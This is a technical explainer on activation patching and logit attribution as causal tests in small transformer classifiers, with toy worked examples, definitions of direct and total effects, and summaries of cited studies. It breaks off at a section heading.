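# Activation patching and logit attribution as causal tests in small transformer classifiers

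## What a small transformer classifier computes and what counts as a causal test

Activation patching and logit attribution are two methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce its answer. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. Logit attribution splits the score of a class into the amounts that each part adds to it. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, and most published work with them concerns large language models. They apply just as well to transformer classifiers, which use the same type of network to sort inputs into a few classes. These classifiers can be small enough for an experimenter to test every part.

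Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a typical small transformer classifier, with two layers and roughly 500,000 parameters, on a number theory problem. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many, while a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many, all generated by one solution and a finite set of others. The network receives 128 numbers for each curve, derived from counts of the equation's solutions modulo primes, and predicts whether the rank is 0 or 1 with about 99% accuracy.

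### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It begins with the embedding, which turns each of the 128 input numbers into a vector. These vectors also happen to have 128 entries. The model then puts one extra vector in front of the sequence, at the CLS (short for "classification") position. This vector is learned and is the same for every curve, so at this stage it holds no information about the input.

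Each of the 129 positions now has a vector, called its residual stream, that later steps add to but never overwrite. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Anything that adds to the stream is called a *component*. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) uses the term for attention layers, single attention heads, MLP layers, individual MLP neurons and, for simplicity, the embedding.

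Each layer starts with attention, and each layer of Konda's model has four attention heads working side by side. A head first multiplies the stream at every position j by a learned matrix, which gives a value vector vⱼ. For each receiving position i it then forms a weighted average of the value vectors,

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

and finally it multiplies rᵢ by a second learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i. The weights Aᵢⱼ make up the attention pattern. They come from two further learned projections, a "query" computed at the receiving position and a "key" computed at the sending one. The head takes the dot product of query and key, rescales it, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Elhage and colleagues stress that this makes two separable operations of attention: one set of matrices determines which positions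 a head draws on, and another determines what it carries over from them.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows attention and has 512 neurons in this model. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the vector at one position, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then scales its own learned vector by the result and adds it to the stream. In matrix form, the layer computes W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Attention and the MLP layer each work on a normalized copy of the stream, shifted and rescaled so that its entries have a standard mean and spread.

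The second layer repeats all this with different weights. What remains at the end is a final vector c at the CLS position, and the class scores, or logits, are the dot products of c with one weight vector per class. With two classes only the gap between the scores matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. Konda therefore works with the logit difference,

Δ = w⁽⁰⁾·c − w⁽¹⁾·c = v·c, where v = w⁽⁰⁾ − w⁽¹⁾.

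The classifier predicts rank 0 when the logit difference Δ is positive and rank 1 when it is negative. The probability of rank 0 is 1/(1 + e^−Δ), so a Δ of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 95%.

### How inputs reach the answer

Normalization and MLP layers process each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. *Sightline* (2026), a method for tracing data through applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact. In Konda's classifier, the CLS vector starts out the same for every curve, so any information it later contains about a particular curve must have come through an attention head at the CLS position. That information can take an indirect route. For example, a head in the first layer can carry it from position 31 to position 13, and a head in the second layer can then carry it to CLS. After the second attention step, the other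 128 positions no longer affect the output, because nothing uses what the last MLP layer computes there.

Language models combine the same parts differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the model scores every word fragment in its vocabulary at every position. Konda's classifier produces two scores, at the CLS position only. It could not work with a causal mask, because the CLS position comes first and could attend only to itself.

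Some classifiers keep the mask. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses it in small networks that classify strings of brackets. These networks predict the class at an end marker placed after the last bracket, where the mask hides none of the string.

Other classifiers have no special position and pool the final vectors of all positions into one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) found that pooling and an added token work about equally well for images once each has a suitable learning rate, although *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) cites it for the claim that the added token performs better. The choice matters more for interpretation than for accuracy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (2025), Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues studied a three-layer network that identifies which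 of nine speakers produced a recording of Japanese vowels. The network takes the largest value of each entry of the final vector over 25 time steps, so any time step can contribute to the class scores without a final attention step. Convolutional layers before the transformer mix neighbouring time steps, so each position inside the transformer already covers a short stretch of sound.

### Present, contributing, or causing a change

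Researchers make claims of quite different strength about such a network, often in similar words.

The weakest claim is that some information is present in a component or a position. The usual evidence is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from the network's internal vectors. Konda fitted a linear regression to the final CLS vectors of rank-0 curves and recovered the logarithm of L(E,1) with an R² of 0.94, although the network's training labels contained only ranks. L(E,1) is a number that mathematicians attach to each curve, and it is zero at rank 1. The regression shows that the quantity can be recovered from the vectors, but not whether the class scores depend on it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore urge care over what researchers conclude from the mere presence of information.

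A second claim is that a component contributes to the output. Logit attribution supports this kind of claim by calculating how much a component, such as an attention head, added to the logit difference in a given run. The method doesn't intervene on the model, and the amount may be a poor guide to what the output would have been without the head, because later components might have behaved differently too.

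The third claim, that changing a component changes the output, requires an experiment. The experimenter replaces the component's value, recomputes the rest of the network, and compares the output with that of the untouched run. Ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and activation patching are both tests of this kind, but reading an attention pattern or training a probe is not.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, measured how far the presence of information and its causal influence can diverge in one classifier, a 12-layer image transformer with a CLS position, trained to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. By the middle layers, a probe could predict the count from the CLS vector with over 90% accuracy, but copying that vector from a run on an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one changed the answer only in the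 final layers. At the positions of the shapes, the middle-layer vectors predicted the count poorly, yet copying one across could still flip the answer. The final-layer vectors there predicted the count very well, but copying them had no effect. The architecture partly explains this lack of effect, because after the last attention step nothing at those positions can reach CLS, but it doesn't explain the middle-layer results. These results come from a single trained network and 20 pairs of images, which is enough to show that presence and causal influence can diverge but too little to show how often they do.

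*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the internal features a probe relied on with those that a model's choice between "true" and "false" was most sensitive to. It similarly concluded that many of the probe's features had little effect on the model's behaviour.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by their level on Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which runs from associations through interventions to counterfactuals about a single case, and argues that evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. On this account, a successful intervention supports the claim that a specific edit changes a specific measure of the output on the inputs tested. It does not show that the edited component is *the* mechanism, or that the effect will persist on other kinds of input.

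### Direct and total effect

"Changing the component changes the output" is still ambiguous, because a change can affect the output through several paths. A first-layer head adds its output to the stream at the CLS position, and that addition stays in the stream and enters the final dot product. It also changes the inputs to the first MLP layer, the second-layer heads and the second MLP layer, and so may change their outputs.

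McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate these routes with two definitions. Let Y be the output, here the logit difference, on some fixed input, and let an experimenter change a component Z from its normal value z to another value z′. The *total effect* is the change in Y when every later component recomputes:

total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z).

For the *direct effect* the experimenter makes the same change but holds all the other components at the values they had in the normal run:

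direct effect = Y(Z = z′, all others as before) − Y(Z = z).

The component can then affect the output only through the residual stream. Either effect can be large while the other is zero. A component whose output is used only as input to a later one has a total effect but no direct effect. If a later component cancels whatever an earlier one adds, the earlier one has a direct effect but no total effect. McGrath and colleagues found that in a language model with 7 billion parameters, removing early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects, while the effect of removing the very last layers was almost entirely direct.

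McGrath and colleagues note that only units at the position where the model produces its output can have a direct effect, since everything else has to pass through an attention head first. In Konda's classifier that is the CLS position, so a neuron that fires at position 31 has a direct effect of exactly zero, however much the answer depends on it. In a pooled classifier such as that of Kalnāre and colleagues, a component at any time step has a direct effect if it changes one of the maxima.

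The term "total effect" has two meanings. In causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics from which patching borrows much of its theory, it refers to the change in output when the whole *input* changes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses it that way. Ablation and patching measure the total effect of a component, in the sense used by McGrath and colleagues.

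### What small size makes possible

McGrath and colleagues point out that an experimenter knows a neural network's complete causal structure and can read or set any value in it, but that the values are numerous and unlabeled. A small classifier has fewer values to test. Patching every position in both layers of Konda's network, one at a time, takes 258 runs per pair of inputs. Kalnāre and colleagues patched every combination of layer, head and time step in theirs, for a total of 600 patches. Each of these patches gives an exact result because the network recomputes its output. In large models, researchers often use approximations such as attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of many patches at once.

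In a small model, an experimenter can also remove every combination of heads. Konda's network has eight heads, so this would take 256 runs per input. GPT-2 small, a language model used in many patching studies, has 144 heads and more than 10⁴³ combinations.

Small networks also take little compute to retrain. A pattern in one network may be an accident of its random starting weights or the order of its training data, and the only way to find out is to train more copies. Konda trained 50 copies that differed only in the random seed. Li and colleagues trained 270 bracket classifiers with one to three layers, 15 for each of 18 combinations of settings.

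### A toy classifier

Even a network with 500,000 parameters is too large to check by hand, so the following example uses a much smaller classifier that keeps the essential parts: one attention head, one neuron and a logit difference. It has no normalization, and its value vectors are single numbers.

The head attends from the CLS position to three input positions with fixed weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its output o is the weighted sum of the three values. The neuron computes h = max(0, o − 1), and the logit difference is 10h − 3. Both o and h are in the residual stream at the CLS position, but the readout weight on o is zero, so the head can influence the class only through the neuron.

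Patching experiments use a pair of inputs, called clean and corrupted, on which the model's output differs. On the clean input, the three values are 1, 2 and 4, and the head's output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6. On the corrupted input, the values are 1, 1 and −6, and the head's output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−6) = 0.3. This is below the neuron's threshold of 1, so the neuron stays at zero.

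| Quantity | Clean input | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Values at the three positions | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 1, −6 |
| Head output o | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Neuron h = max(0, o − 1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Logit difference 10h − 3 | +3 | −3 |
| Probability of the first class | 95% | 5% |

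## Logit attribution: splitting a class score among components

Logit attribution is possible because components only add to the residual stream, which makes the final vector c at the CLS position a sum:

c = e + Σ aₕ + Σ mₗ,

where e is the embedding at that position, aₕ is the vector that head h added there, and mₗ is the vector that MLP layer l added. Leaving the final normalization aside for the moment, the logit difference is the dot product of c with v, the difference between the two class weight vectors, plus a constant b if the classes have bias terms. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so

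Δ = v·e + Σ v·aₕ + Σ v·mₗ + b.

Each term is one component's contribution. A positive term favours the first class and a negative term the second.

The formula gives each head its own term, although most software computes the heads of a layer together, with one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one block per head and summing the blocks' outputs gives the same result. If the attention layer also adds a constant vector, that vector needs a separate term because it belongs to no particular head.

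*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applies the same decomposition to reward models, which are language models that output a single score for the quality of a response. The weight vector for that output replaces v, and the sum again includes an embedding term and a bias.

Konda lists only heads and MLP layers in the sum for the elliptic-curve classifier. Without the embedding term, which is the same for every curve, the contributions don't add up to Δ.

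### Down to a single neuron

An MLP layer's output is itself a sum. If neuron k has activation hₖ and output vector uₖ, its contribution is

hₖ × (v·uₖ),

its activation times a fixed readout weight. The constant vector that the layer adds contributes a further fixed amount. In a network such as Konda's, where activations are never negative, the sign of the readout weight settles which class a neuron can favour directly. A head has no such restriction and can favour different classes on different inputs.

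The toy classifier has no embedding term, so its logit difference splits into three contributions.

| Contribution | Clean input | Corrupted input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, 0 × o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron, 10 × h | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Bias | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Logit difference | +3 | −3 | 6 |

The head's attribution is zero on both inputs, even though all of the neuron's information comes from the head. Setting the head's output to zero on the clean input would switch the neuron off and move Δ from +3 to −3. Attribution measures only the head's direct effect. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, calls the part that passes through later layers the indirect effect.

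A similar gap appears in trained models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a language model with 4 billion parameters that had to give a sentence one of two invented labels after seeing a few labelled examples, in effect a two-class decision. Heads in the upper layers look up the matching label, and heads in the last six layers turn the result into a score. When a change of class in the prompt moved the logit difference by −1.33, attention in the last six layers directly contributed −1.12, and attention in the nine layers before them only −0.36. In a patching experiment on other prompts, however, copying the outputs of twenty lookup heads reproduced about 60% of the effect of changing the prompt, even though later components made most of the direct contribution to the score.

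Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a related problem in a small transformer that separates jets of particles produced by top quarks from other jets. When they applied the trained classification layer to the vectors of earlier layers, the model seemed to reach its decision in one step, at the first layer that collects information for the class. But probes trained separately on the earlier layers could already separate the jets with an AUC of about 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the class information was already present in directions that the classification layer doesn't use.

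### What the final LayerNorm does to the sum

Most transformers normalize the final vector before they compute the scores. The usual operation, LayerNorm, is

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β cause no trouble, since the first two steps apply to each component's vector separately and the last adds a constant. Dividing by σ does, because σ depends on all the components together.

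The standard fix is to freeze σ at the value it had in the run. The contribution of a component with output xᵢ, whose entries have mean μᵢ, is then

v·(γ ⊙ (xᵢ − μᵢ))/σ,

and v·β joins the bias. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this method on a two-layer transformer. With a simpler normalization that doesn't subtract the mean, Gao and Gao checked that the contributions added up to the model's own logit difference, and found an average error of 0.045.

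Freezing the scale splits the score correctly among components, but a component's share may not match how much the score would change without it. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), normalization divides it by its length of 5, and v is (1, 0). The score is 3/5 = 0.6. If one component supplied (1.5, 2), its contribution with the scale frozen is 1.5/5 = 0.3, half the total. Without that component, the vector would be (1.5, 2), its length would be 2.5, and the score would still be 0.6. The component made the vector longer without changing its direction, and normalization removed the extra length.

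*READ* (2026) raises this objection for a video classifier, where 32–44% of the readout vector lay along the stream and so rewarded the stream's length alone. The paper replaces the fixed readout vector with a gradient averaged over the path the stream takes as each block adds to it.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from freezing the LayerNorm scale σ in GPT-2 small. For each head, they compared the frozen-scale contribution to the correct word's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and recomputed σ. The two differed by 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. The error was zero after they fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm. An error of that size need not change the ranking of components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*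 (2023) compared neuron contributions with direct effects measured by patching and found the same pattern, with differences only in magnitude.

Freezing σ could be less safe in a small classifier than in GPT-2, since each of a dozen components can make up a large part of the final vector. The check that Baroni and colleagues used takes little compute because it repeats only the last normalization and the readout.

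The formula also assumes that the network normalizes a copy of the stream rather than the stream itself. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that the original BERT normalizes the stream after each addition, so models of that type need a different decomposition.

### Large contributions that separate nothing

A component can make a large contribution to the logit difference, Δ, on every input without distinguishing the classes. Suppose component A contributes +8 on every input, while component B contributes −6 on inputs of the first class and −10 on inputs of the second. Δ is then +2 for the first class and −2 for the second, so the classifier is always right. On a first-class input, A looks like the most important component, but only B distinguishes the classes. A sets the threshold. Without it, Δ would be negative on every input and the classifier would always choose the second class.

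For this reason, contributions need to be compared between classes. The simplest comparison is the average contribution on one class minus the average on the other, which is 0 for A and 4 for B. Konda instead used variation across curves and found that the attention heads together account for less than 15% of the variance of the logit difference. Such percentages need careful interpretation. When contributions rise and fall together, their separate variances don't add up to the variance of Δ, although their covariances with Δ always do.

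*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) tested whether components of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, make contributions that stay constant across images. Replacing the direct contributions of all MLP layers with their averages over a large image collection lowered classification accuracy by only 1–3%. This result covers only the direct contributions, because later attention layers still received the original MLP outputs. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) likewise treats CLIP's initial class vector as a general starting point without cues about any particular class.

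### Erasure

Attribution can also give a component a large contribution that a later component cancels. Suppose component A contributes +4 to a class score, and component B, in a later layer, takes A's output as input and adds its negative, contributing −4. The rest of the network contributes +1.

| Run | A | B | Rest | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +4 | −4 | +1 | +1 |
| A removed | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
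| B removed | +4 | 0 | +1 | +5 |

Both figures for the normal run are correct as direct effects. But removing A changes nothing, because B then has nothing to cancel, so the +4 does not measure A's overall influence on the answer.

A network might cancel earlier components' outputs to reuse limited space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observed that a transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions. They saw hints that some components clear space in the stream by adding the negative of what earlier ones put there, and called this "memory management".

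Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that later heads removed an earlier head's output in a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional stream. They measured how much of a head's output b remained in a later stream vector a with the ratio a·b/‖b‖², which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when it is gone. Across 300 text samples, the ratio for one first-layer head stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention step, where the median fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads together removed about 91% of the output.

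To test whether these six heads were responding to the first one, the researchers subtracted its output from the vectors the six use to compute their values. The ratio after the attention step then stayed at 0.91. This intervention is the strongest part of the study, because the opposite-looking outputs alone could have been a coincidence.

When measured on the model's two most likely next words at every position of 30 texts, the logit contributions of the early head and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what the early head appeared to contribute.

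Finally, they built four prompts on which attribution credited the early head with a substantial share of the correct answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its contribution to "bottom" over "top" hardly changed, whereas those of four other highly ranked heads changed greatly. The early head raised "bottom" over "top" whatever the text was about, so its contribution on the cupboard prompt was not evidence that it had used the prompt.

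The study covers one head in one model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and adding patching experiments. In a two-class model, comparing contributions between classes follows the first recommendation and would reveal a head that favors the same class whatever the input. The comparison would miss erasure of a signal that differs between the classes, because both the original contribution and its cancellation would vary with the class.

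### Comparing readouts with interventions

Several studies have tested directly whether components that look important in a readout also change the answer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, August 2026) did this on a 27-billion-parameter language model. Each prompt contained a passage in some language and a table that assigned symbols to four languages. The model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri then copied in internal values from a run on a passage in another language. If the patch transferred the language, the model should choose the symbol that the original prompt's table assigned to the new language.

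Mazaheri used a Jacobian lens to see which language the model represented internally. The lens multiplies an internal vector by the average derivative of the final vector with respect to that internal vector, then applies the model's normalization and output weights. Like logit attribution, it turns an internal vector into output scores, but it also accounts for the average effect of later layers.

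Patching the attention output of one middle layer moved the readout clearly towards the new language, but the model switched to the predicted symbol in only 1 of 80 pairs. When the whole residual stream was patched at the same layer and positions, the model switched in 29 of 80. The attention patch raised the predicted symbol's score relative to the wrong alternatives, but usually not enough to make it the highest. Mazaheri also patched a single head of that layer. The three patches shifted the readout by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the predicted symbol's relative score differed by a factor of 7.4.

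Patching the residual stream replaces everything accumulated so far, so a larger effect on the answer is expected. However, the lens readouts hardly reflected this difference. Removing the new language's readout direction from the patched stream left at least half of the patch's effect, so the stream must also have carried relevant information outside that direction.

Nadaf compared attribution with patching in two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Across the 64 attention and MLP layers of each model, the average rank correlation between the size of a layer's contribution and the size of its patching effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one example, the last three MLP layers had the largest contributions, while the first two had the largest patching effects. Nadaf's explanation is that late layers are redundant and everything else depends on early ones. The experiment's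 design also widens the gap, because attribution counted only what a layer added at the final position, while each patch replaced the layer's output at every position. The correlations come from only three pairs of responses per model.

In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tested logit attribution on a 12-layer classifier that separates malicious prompts from benign ones. They computed each head's contribution as its output times the difference of the class weight vectors, ignoring normalization, and found that some heads shifted the score toward one class and some toward the other. They then removed the six heads with the strongest contributions on correctly classified benign prompts. On 30,000 prompts, this lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, by only 0.015. Although the heads were chosen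 for their contributions on benign prompts, removing them made the model catch 273 fewer attacks and classify 47 more benign prompts correctly. Bouger and colleagues suspect that other heads compensate, but testing this requires intervening on several components at once.

### The case for attribution

Attribution is still a good measure of the direct effect. The result is exact if the network has no final normalization; otherwise, it is exact for a fixed scale. The method needs only one run and no corrupted input, so the experimenter can't choose a bad second input or put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. The contributions must also add up to the score, which makes mistakes in the calculation easy to detect.

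Attribution takes much less compute than patching on big models. In Nadaf's tests, attribution took about 10 seconds per pair of responses, while patching all 64 layers took roughly 30 minutes. On a small classifier, patching is practical too, but attribution still gives a figure for every neuron on every input with almost no extra compute.

Logit attribution can also rule out explanations. Gao and Gao found that no head directly contributed more than 0.2 to the logit difference, so if the heads' direct contributions add up to a difference of 1.3, at least seven heads must contribute. For neurons in the last MLP layer, attribution is close to a full causal test. No later component can use or cancel their outputs, so a neuron's contribution at the CLS position equals the total effect of setting its activation to zero, apart from the change in the LayerNorm scale.

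## Activation patching: procedure, score and design choices

Logit attribution describes a run as it happened, whereas activation patching changes a run and measures how far the logit difference Δ moves.

Current practice comes mostly from two papers on language models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared variants of the method and found that they could lead to different conclusions about the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, wrote a practical guide to running these experiments and interpreting their results. Most of their advice applies equally to classifiers.

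### Two directions and a score

Denoising puts clean values into the run on the corrupted input:

1. Choose a clean and a corrupted input on which the model's outputs differ.
2. Run the model on the clean input. Record Δ and save the value of every component under test.
3. Run the model on the corrupted input and record Δ.
4. Run the model on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one component's value with its saved clean value.
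5. Let all later components recompute, and record the patched Δ.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every component, and the whole procedure for many pairs of inputs.

The recovery score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted).

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it restored the full clean logit difference. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies the same ratio to a transformer that predicts a number from a table, with the prediction in place of Δ.

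Noising goes the other way:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and save the value of every component under test.
2. Run the model on the clean input, but overwrite one component's value with its saved corrupted value.
3. Let all later components recompute, and record the patched Δ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every component and pair.

The matching score is the share of the gap that the patch destroys, (Δ_clean − Δ_patched) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted).

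Both scores divide by the gap, so a trivial change can produce a large score when a pair's gap is small. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, advises that the model should generally perform well on both kinds of input.

In a classifier, either member of a pair can serve as the clean input. Noising a pair is the same experiment as denoising it with the roles reversed, so *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers both directions with denoising alone. The choice of clean class still matters, because a network may recognize one class by a feature and the other only by that feature's absence.

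### The toy classifier, position by position

In the toy classifier, a head averages three values with fixed weights, and a neuron fires only if the average exceeds 1. Δ is +3 on the clean input and −3 on the corrupted one, so the gap is 6. Patching one value at a time gives these results:

| Position (weight) | Values after denoising | Δ | Recovered | Values after noising | Δ | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
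| 1 (0.6) | 1, 1, −6 | −3 | 0 | 1, 2, 4 | +3 | 0 |
| 2 (0.3) | 1, 2, −6 | −3 | 0 | 1, 1, 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 (0.1) | 1, 1, 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1, 2, −6 | −3 | 1 |

Position 1 scores zero in both directions because its value is 1 on both inputs, so each patch replaces a number with itself. The zero score therefore doesn't show that the classifier would work without position 1, which receives the most attention.

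At position 2, patching the clean value into the corrupted run raises the head's output from 0.3 to 0.6. This is still below the neuron's threshold, so Δ doesn't change. Patching the corrupted value into the clean run lowers the head's output from 1.6 to 1.3 and removes half the gap. The clean score therefore depends on position 2, which denoising alone would not have revealed.

Position 3 has the smallest attention weight but the largest effect. Patching its corrupted value alone into the clean run produces the full corrupted score, while patching its clean value alone into the corrupted run brings Δ only to 0, where the classifier is undecided.

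The three scores add up to 0.5 in one direction and 1.5 in the other, because the threshold makes the effect of one position depend on the others. Each score is the result of a separate experiment, not a share of a total.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as testing whether a value is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as testing whether the value is necessary to maintain it. They give two extreme cases. If the output requires both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it.

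Trained models show similar disagreements. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) patched a transformer that receives images of galaxies and measurements of their brightness. The corrupted input kept a galaxy's brightness data but used another galaxy's image. The two directions gave the same result for the first block of the network but differed for later blocks, where noising any one block removed at most 3.6% of the gap in accuracy.

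### The corrupted input

A patching experiment detects only components whose values differ between the two inputs. A minimal edit, such as one changed value or word, therefore lets the experimenter study one property and hold the rest fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that process the language.

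A minimal edit also hides the role of whatever the two inputs share, as at position 1 of the toy classifier. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a case in a model of Python code. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching between them would have missed the part of the network that copies the name to the end of the prompt, even though the task needed that part. The researchers used mean ablation instead.

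The alternative for a classifier is a random input of the other class. This changes everything that distinguishes the classes, but also much that doesn't, so a large effect is harder to attribute to one property. There is little choice for data like Konda's, where each input is 128 numbers from one elliptic curve and editing a single number may create a list that belongs to no curve. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a network and a wide range of inputs for confirming a finished explanation.

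A third option is to add random noise to the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping in a similar word, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with word swaps.

Zhang and Nanda found a likely reason in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Three of the model's heads copy the name they attend to, and on clean sentences they gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of an earlier group of heads gave a recovery score of 1.04 after a word swap but only 0.49 after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted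 how the heads work as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative but recommend swaps wherever a suitable substitute exists.

The results also depend on which words are changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching detected only one of the three name-copying heads, but almost every variant of the method detected all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary".

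In later work, Mueller and colleagues argue that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If the corrupted sentence contains a random name, the model has to prefer the correct name to a random one, which is a different problem from choosing between John and Mary. Their benchmark therefore fixes the corrupted input for each original in advance.

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to image classifiers. The second input is a blank image. The researchers copy in the internal vectors from one region of the real image and read the class score at the CLS position. Because the blank image contains no evidence for any class, this measures support for one class rather than a choice between two. However, the vectors at all other positions still come from the blank image, which is unlike anything in the usual training data.

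### The metric

Logit difference, probability and the predicted label can rank the same patches differently. Adding 2 to Δ raises the probability of the first class by 46 percentage points if Δ starts at −1, but by only 4 points if it starts at +3. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to it directly, whatever its starting value.

Probability also cannot fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a patch could lower that average by at most 0.03. One head that works against the correct answer scored −0.022, which was too close to the average score for their detection rule to flag it. Scoring by logit difference did reveal the head. The toy classifier has the same problem because its first class has a probability of 5% in the corrupted run, so a patch that pushes further towards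 the second class can lower it by at most 5 percentage points.

The label shows only whether Δ crosses zero, so it would not show the effect of position 3 in the denoising experiment, where Δ moves from −3 to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such binary metrics suitable for confirming a complete explanation but not for finding its parts, because many components contribute without changing the outcome on their own.

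Accuracy can also mislead when classes are unequal in size. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to numbers from 0 to 999. Some networks still predicted the thousands digit accurately after the researchers set the attention output to zero. But only seven of the thousand inputs produce a thousands digit of 1, so a network that always answers 0 is right 99.3% of the time. Smithline and Mascioli therefore do not treat the result as proof that the rest of the network computes this digit.

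A patch can raise the logit-difference score just by erasing class information. If Δ is +3 on one input and −3 on the other, such a patch can bring Δ to 0 and score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking whether the correct answer's logit rose or the wrong one's fell. This doesn't help much with two classes, because only the difference affects the prediction. A better check is to patch in a neutral value. In the toy classifier, replacing the −6 at position 3 with 0 raises the head's output only to 0.9, and Δ stays at −3. So the recovery of 0.5 required the clean value, not just the removal of the corrupted one.

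Scores outside the range from 0 to 1 are worth checking, but a valid patch can score above 1. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found recovery above 1 in one language model and concluded that the patch was invalid because recovery cannot exceed 1. That rule is too strict. If the corrupted values in the toy classifier were 1, 3 and −6, Δ would still be −3, and denoising position 3 would raise it to +6, a recovery of 1.5. Recovery exceeds 1 here because the corrupted input has more support for the first class at position 2 than the clean input does.

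### The unit and the place

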